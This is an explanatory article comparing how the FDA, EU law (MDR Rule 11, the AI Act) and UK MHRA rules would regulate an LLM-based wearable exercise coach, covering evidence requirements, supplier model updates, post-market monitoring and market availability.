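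The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device, but for a consumer wearable, the alternatives miss an important part of the risk. A shadow deployment would record an AI exercise coach's advice without showing it to users. Cardiologists could then judge whether the advice for people with heart disease was safe, but the test couldn't show whether those people would have followed it, misunderstood it or stopped seeing their doctor. Tests with trained actors can also miss problems, because actors describe symptoms more clearly than many patients do. A prospective study seems necessary for a product that gives unsupervised exercise plans to people with heart failure, though probably not for a sleep summary.

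The FDA also asks what the product should be compared with. For many devices the standard might be a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, which could be a delayed appointment or no care.

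### When the supplier changes the model

Many health products run on an LLM that another company develops and updates. Suppose a company tests an AI exercise coach for heart patients in March, and the LLM's supplier replaces the model in June. The company hasn't changed its own software, but the coach may ask fewer questions before writing a plan, or refuse requests it used to handle well. The company may not know what the supplier changed.

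The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. A contract could require the supplier to give advance notice and let the maker stay on a fixed version for a time, but the maker would still have to switch if the supplier later retired that version. Innolitics has proposed repeating a standard test every night, which could catch unannounced changes.

After an update, the maker could repeat the product's pre-release test and compare the scores. Detecting a rare problem this way takes many questions. If the update raised the share of dangerous replies from 1% to 2%, the test would need about 2,300 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The maker should also separately check any question where a wrong answer could be fatal.

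The FDA is considering a range of controls over updates. For some updates, the maker might only need to document the change in its own quality system, while others might need the FDA's permission first. A predetermined change control plan is an option between these two, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. UpDoc has such a plan for new languages and sensors. Writing one for a new LLM is much harder, because nobody can describe the weaknesses of a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan could at least specify the tests that any new model must pass and commit the maker to returning to the old version if the new one fails.

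### How a master file would work

To learn more about the LLMs inside medical products, the FDA also proposes a Foundation Model Device Master File, which an LLM developer could voluntarily send to the agency. The file might describe the model's design, training data sources, known failures in health care and results for different groups of people, along with the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a company that builds a medical device on the model could then refer to the file in its own application, and FDA staff could read the file.

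Under the arrangement, device makers wouldn't each have to seek the same confidential information. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its finished product is safe and effective.

Confidentiality limits the files' benefit, because FDA reviewers might learn that a model handles kidney disease badly while the company building a diet coach on it never finds out. The agency could ask the company for extra kidney disease tests, but it would be safer if model developers also had to share known medical failures with the companies that use their models. The FDA asks what would make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The most likely incentive is commercial, since device makers may prefer a model that makes their own FDA review easier.

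### What commenters want

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that doesn't legally count as a device. It also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Before the paper came out, the electronics makers' association CTA had argued that the FDA should first check whether its existing rules cover these products, and avoid requirements that block new uses.

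Clinicians are more concerned about who is responsible when a device fails. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is even stronger for wearables, because someone who uses a coach at home has no hospital or other institution to check the software and report problems for them.

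Patients also sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Public demands for safety go back at least to the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI devices, in November 2024. The FDA's summary of that meeting's public hearing includes a call for stronger regulation of consumer health devices that use generative AI, with clear notices to users and prompt removal of unsafe products.

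ATA Action, the telehealth group, supports the two axes and wants the FDA to compare AI devices with the care patients would realistically get. According to Pennic, the group argues that in many rural and poor areas the alternative is a six-month wait or no care at all. This is a fair point, but the same product can also draw people away from good care. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of seriously ill users to treatment, while a doctor would get 95% there. If all of them use the chatbot instead of a doctor, it does more good than harm only if fewer than 84% would otherwise have seen one (0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84). A maker that relies on ATA Action's argument should therefore have to show who its users are and what they would have done without the product.

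### What monitoring could catch, and how soon

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring after release. TEMPO already makes a similar trade for a few selected products. Innolitics strongly favours the idea and proposed it to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version and one group of people, can bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal failures that nobody predicted. These points are all true, but if a fault is found only through monitoring, users have already been exposed to it.

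Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade in practice. Existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The new monitoring duties might also require new legal powers.

The FDA describes three monitoring methods: repeating the exam, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift (gradual change in users, data or performance). The table compares these methods with injury reports. Its timings are rough estimates that assume the maker acts promptly.

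| Method | What it could detect | How soon | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the exam | Known faults that return after an update | Hours or days | Situations that the exam doesn't cover |
| Clinicians' review of samples | Advice that looks unsafe in the conversation | Days to months | Very rare errors, and danger from facts the user never mentioned |
| Watching for drift | Changes in users, sensor data or typical advice | Days or weeks | Faults present since release |
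| Injury reports | Sudden harm that someone connects to the advice | Weeks or months | Delayed harm, or harm that looks like ordinary illness |

How well the clinicians' review works depends heavily on which conversations they read. Suppose an exercise coach sends three replies a week to each of 100,000 people, and an update makes one reply in 1,000 dangerous. The coach then sends 300 dangerous replies a week. Clinicians who read 500 random replies a week have only a 39% chance of seeing a dangerous one in the first week. They would need six weeks to reach a 95% chance, and the coach would have sent 1,800 dangerous replies by then.

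If all the dangerous replies go to the 5,000 users with heart disease, the clinicians could find the problem much faster by reviewing only those users' replies. One in 50 would be dangerous, so reading about 150 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one within the first week. But the maker can only choose this sample if it knows who has heart disease. If a user never mentioned the illness, a dangerous plan looks sensible to the reviewer, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

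The FDA also asks whether another AI system could supervise the product. Such a system could read every reply, which would solve the sampling problem but not the problem of missing facts. The maker would have to test the supervisor, preferably on conversations in which clinicians had already found dangerous advice.

Some harms would probably never appear in reports. To report an injury, someone must notice it, suspect the advice and know whom to tell. Few people would connect a coach with a late thyroid diagnosis, or with an ME/CFS relapse that began two days after a walk. If a user dies at home after a reassuring answer, the family may not know about the conversation. According to a Mondaq article about mental health chatbots, consumers may not be able to tell medical devices from wellness apps. Even a user who suspects the advice may therefore not know that the FDA wants to hear from them.

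Harm from a product is also hard to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. Among 100,000 coach users with heart disease, perhaps 2,000 would have a heart attack in a year anyway. If the coach raised that risk by a fifth, 2,400 would have one, but none of the 400 extra cases would look unusual.

Only random assignment would show whether the coach had caused the increase. The company could give the coach's advice to a random half of these users and link both groups to hospital records. After a year, it would expect about 1,000 heart attacks in the group without the advice and 1,200 in the group with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A 5% increase in risk would produce only about 50 extra heart attacks and could easily go unnoticed. Makers could also release each major update to a random group first, which would limit how many people are exposed and provide a comparison.

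The trade therefore makes sense for errors that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, such as a coach recommending slightly too much exercise to healthy people. It is a bad trade for a function that tells people whether to seek care, because the worst error is false reassurance, which users rarely complain about. Such a function needs strong evidence before release, and its maker should agree in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the product.

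## The same wearable coach under European Union and United Kingdom law

While the FDA was asking how to rate the risk of generative AI, the European Union already had a rule that sorts medical software by the harm a wrong output could cause. Whether that rule covers a wearable coach depends mainly on the maker's claims about it.

Suppose a company sells a watch app that passes heart rate and activity data to another company's LLM, which writes a weekly exercise plan. The company first sells the app to anyone who wants to get fitter. It then sells the same app to adults with high blood pressure and promises that the plans will help lower it. The app can make the same mistakes in both cases.

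### When the coach becomes a device

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The regulation's introduction excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for "life-style and well-being purposes".

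The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, revised its guidance on software in June 2025. A draft from that May, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), takes makers through five questions:

1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control one?
3. Does it do more than store, send or search for data?
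4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose?

The fitness coach fails the last question, and the draft lists fitness apps among products that aren't medical software. The blood pressure coach passes because its maker intends it to treat a disease. The draft classes a similar app as a medical device, one that recommends personalised rehabilitation exercises to relieve pain from a muscle or joint condition.

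The MDCG states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device. If the fitness coach recommends sprint training to someone with heart failure, the MDR still doesn't apply, although other consumer law may. The US wellness policy, by contrast, does include low risk as a criterion.

The MDR also defines intended purpose by what the maker writes in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation, and this list doesn't include an LLM's replies. If a user tells the fitness coach about her high blood pressure and it adjusts her plan, the company can therefore argue that it still sells a fitness product. A court might not accept that argument if everyday use contradicts it, but the FDA's 2026 conditions are clearer on this point because they cover a product's outputs as well as its claims.

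### Rule 11 and the risk class

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if changes in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. If several parts of the rules apply, the software is in the highest resulting class.

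A literal reading of Rule 11 could put almost any exercise plan for patients in class III, because a hard workout can kill someone with undiagnosed heart disease. MDCG narrows the rule to harm that is "reasonably likely" if the information is wrong, and offers a grid as a rough guide.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
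| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The blood pressure coach most likely belongs in class IIa, because it guides one part of the patient's care and most of its users are in no immediate danger. A stricter assessor could call high blood pressure serious and the exercise plan a treatment, which would put the coach in class IIb. An added feature could also raise the class. The draft assigns class IIb, for example, to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician to guide diagnosis. If the company let the coach decide whether people with unstable heart failure could train that day, class III would be hard to rule out.

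### What the blood pressure version would have to prove

A maker cannot sell a class IIa device until it has a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices under the MDR. The maker then adds the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules.

Every device also needs a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing process of collecting and assessing clinical data on safety, performance and benefit. MDCG guidance from 2020 divides this into three parts for software. For the coach, the company would first have to show that exercise lowers blood pressure, which published trials already do. It would then have to show that the app reliably turns the watch data into the intended kind of plan, and finally that these plans are safe and useful for people with high blood pressure, including those whose beta-blockers make the usual heart-rate zones wrong.

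Exercise trials can't supply the last part, because they didn't test the coach. The company could use data from a competitor's coach only if the two products were technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. Equivalence would be hard to show for coaches built on different LLMs, so the company would probably need its own study in patients. The MDR doesn't require a randomised trial for every device, but its standard seems stricter than the one UpDoc met in the United States without clinical testing.

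The certificate lasts up to five years, and the notified body audits the company at least once a year, with some visits unannounced. The company must also submit planned changes to the approved design or intended use before making them. If a new LLM counts as a design change, the company has to keep using the old one until the notified body approves the switch, but the supplier may not let it use the old model that long.

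### A proposal that could remove the outside check

The Commission proposed changes to the MDR in December 2025, and lawyers disagree about how the changes would affect Rule 11. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, medical software would generally be in class I, a fundamental change from today. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also expects lower classes for some software, and describes the end of notified body assessment as the main benefit. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above.

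The disagreement is probably about how many products would fall under exceptions to the new default. High blood pressure is a hard case because it rarely threatens someone's life in the short term but causes strokes over years. If the coach moved to class I, the company would still have to do a clinical evaluation, but nobody outside the company would check it before sale.

The proposal isn't law yet, so a coach launched now has to follow the current Rule 11. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament's public health committee leads the work and that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that a vote, probably the committee's, would take place in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then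 have to agree on a text.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device must be assessed by a notified body. The blood pressure coach meets both conditions in class IIa. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, explains that high-risk status doesn't change the device's class, and that makers can build the new duties into their existing quality system and documents.

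Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep automatic logs, and test accuracy and cybersecurity. The logs could help investigators learn what the coach told a patient before a fall. Makers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which is harder when the only person present is the patient.

None of this applies to devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so it applies to the coach.

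During the negotiations, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law. The Council wanted both laws to apply side by side and prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Commission's device proposal reopens the question. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) says it could free medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) says that putting more software in class I could also reduce the number of high-risk systems. Moving the coach from class IIa to class I would therefore remove both the need for a notified body and the high-risk duties. If the proposal passes before August 2028, those duties may never apply to the coach.

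The fitness version isn't high-risk as a medical device, but it could be high-risk if it inferred the user's emotions from her pulse, because the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a separate high-risk use. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion. Both versions must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

The LLM's supplier has its own duties, whichever version the company sells. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested a new model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

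The duty to inform other companies goes further than the FDA's proposed master file, which would be voluntary. But the coach's maker, not the model's supplier, remains responsible for testing whether the model gives safe exercise advice to someone with high blood pressure.

### Britain's older rules and its test programme

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took effect, so Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, says that monitoring general fitness, health or wellbeing is not usually a medical purpose, so the fitness coach would normally be unregulated.

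The blood pressure coach would also be a medical device in Britain, but perhaps in a lower class. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, and a lot of software falls into class I, where the maker declares that its own product complies. The coach could therefore need assessment by a notified body in the EU but no outside assessment in Britain. It would move up a class in Britain if, for example, its maker intended it to diagnose disease directly.

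The government plans to replace these regulations. The MHRA's *Chapter 10*, its response to a consultation, sets out plans to add a definition of software and addresses medical software that reaches British users through foreign websites. A national commission collected evidence in early 2026 on how the rules for AI in healthcare should change. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* summarises the MHRA's guidance on LLMs that write up medical consultations, which doesn't settle the regulatory status of a consumer coach.

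The MHRA has come closer to that question in its AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies work through problems with real products. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* describes an exercise on planning an LLM tool's updates in advance. Such planning could ease the problem of models that change. A later Airlock workshop, in February 2026, considered Nu, an LLM health coach. The British healthcare company Numan offers Nu as a wellness tool but wants it to explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

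MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records these views and notes that they aren't the agency's policy. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps is usually lifestyle advice, but participants felt that the same sentence could be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug. By that reasoning, the fitness coach could be giving medical advice to every user who has high blood pressure, even if its maker never mentions the disease.

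Participants also thought that disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" were not enough, and that a product's real function and risks should decide its status. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with their view that "You have this disease" is medical advice while "You may have this disease" is not, because it leaves the decision to the user. A maker could then avoid regulation by adding the word "may". The FDA's discussion paper, which gives little weight to softer wording, is more convincing here.

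### The same claims in three places

The table compares likely outcomes for three ways of selling the coach. In all three, the app only advises on exercise and doesn't estimate blood pressure.

| Maker's claim | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get fitter" | Not a device | Not usually a device | General wellness product |
| Exercise "may help living well with" high blood pressure | Probably a device, class IIa | Possibly a device, often class I | Can be a general wellness product |
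| "Treats your high blood pressure" | Device, class IIa or IIb | Device, class I or higher | Device, probably with premarket review |

None of the three systems regulates the fitness coach as a medical device, and all three regulate a coach that openly claims to treat disease. They differ most on the middle claim, where an American company could start selling without review and a European one would probably need review by a notified body.

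### What European users can't get

ChatGPT Health shows the clearest documented difference in availability. In January 2026, OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK from the first release. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that the feature opened to adults across the United States on 23 July but remained unavailable in the excluded countries.

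Health Law Blog Sweden (2026) lists the MDR, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the likely reasons. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so a company needs a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent, to use it. But European law can't be the whole explanation, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia either, and OpenAI's help page now lists it as available only in the United States.

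Despite the exclusion, Europeans can still get health advice from ChatGPT by typing their pulse readings into an ordinary conversation and asking whether to train. They lose the automatic connection to their watch and the notices about trends, some of which would be false alarms. They also lose the saved list of their illnesses and medicines.

Christakis (2026), in *The Health AI Agent Rush*, compared five health chatbots and found that all five bundled stronger privacy protections with the connection to health data. The connection raises the legal difficulties in Europe, so companies could have offered the protections there without it. Because they didn't, Europeans who discuss their health with a chatbot lack protections that users elsewhere receive. IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*, a version of the same argument, adds that nobody independently verifies whether the companies keep their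 privacy promises.

Nu, which Numan offers in the UK as a wellness tool, shows that European rules don't keep every LLM coach off the market.

### Too heavy for some products and too weak for others

Device makers have complained about Rule 11 for years. The consultancy Johner Institute warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's ability to innovate. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) supports the Commission's plan to streamline the system and calls for the EU to join a programme in which one audit of a maker's quality system counts in several countries. Some clinicians have similar complaints. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strong device rules but finds certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software and for devices that hospitals build themselves.

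These costs also affect safety. A small company that wants to test its coach properly in people with high blood pressure has to pay for the study, the notified body and the yearly audits. A competitor can call the same coach a fitness product and pay for none of them. Patients may then use the untested version because it is cheaper and came out first.

The Airlock participants worried that users may find a regulated product with strong safeguards too restrictive and turn to a general chatbot that answers everything. They therefore recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice. Some participants worked for companies that would benefit from such a ban. It would also be difficult to enforce, because regulators would have to separate medical advice from the general health information that people also find in books and search engines. The participants also suggested lighter measures,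 including a way to report products used outside their stated purpose and a public statement in which a maker explains why its product isn't a medical device and how it prevents medical use.

A lighter Rule 11 would make it less burdensome for makers to admit a medical purpose, but it wouldn't affect a chatbot whose maker denies that it has one. National authorities normally decide case by case whether a product is a device, but the MDR already lets the Commission decide for a whole category of products after consulting the MDCG. The Commission could use this power to decide whether a chatbot that reads a person's watch data and advises them about their illness is a medical device, regardless of any disclaimer.
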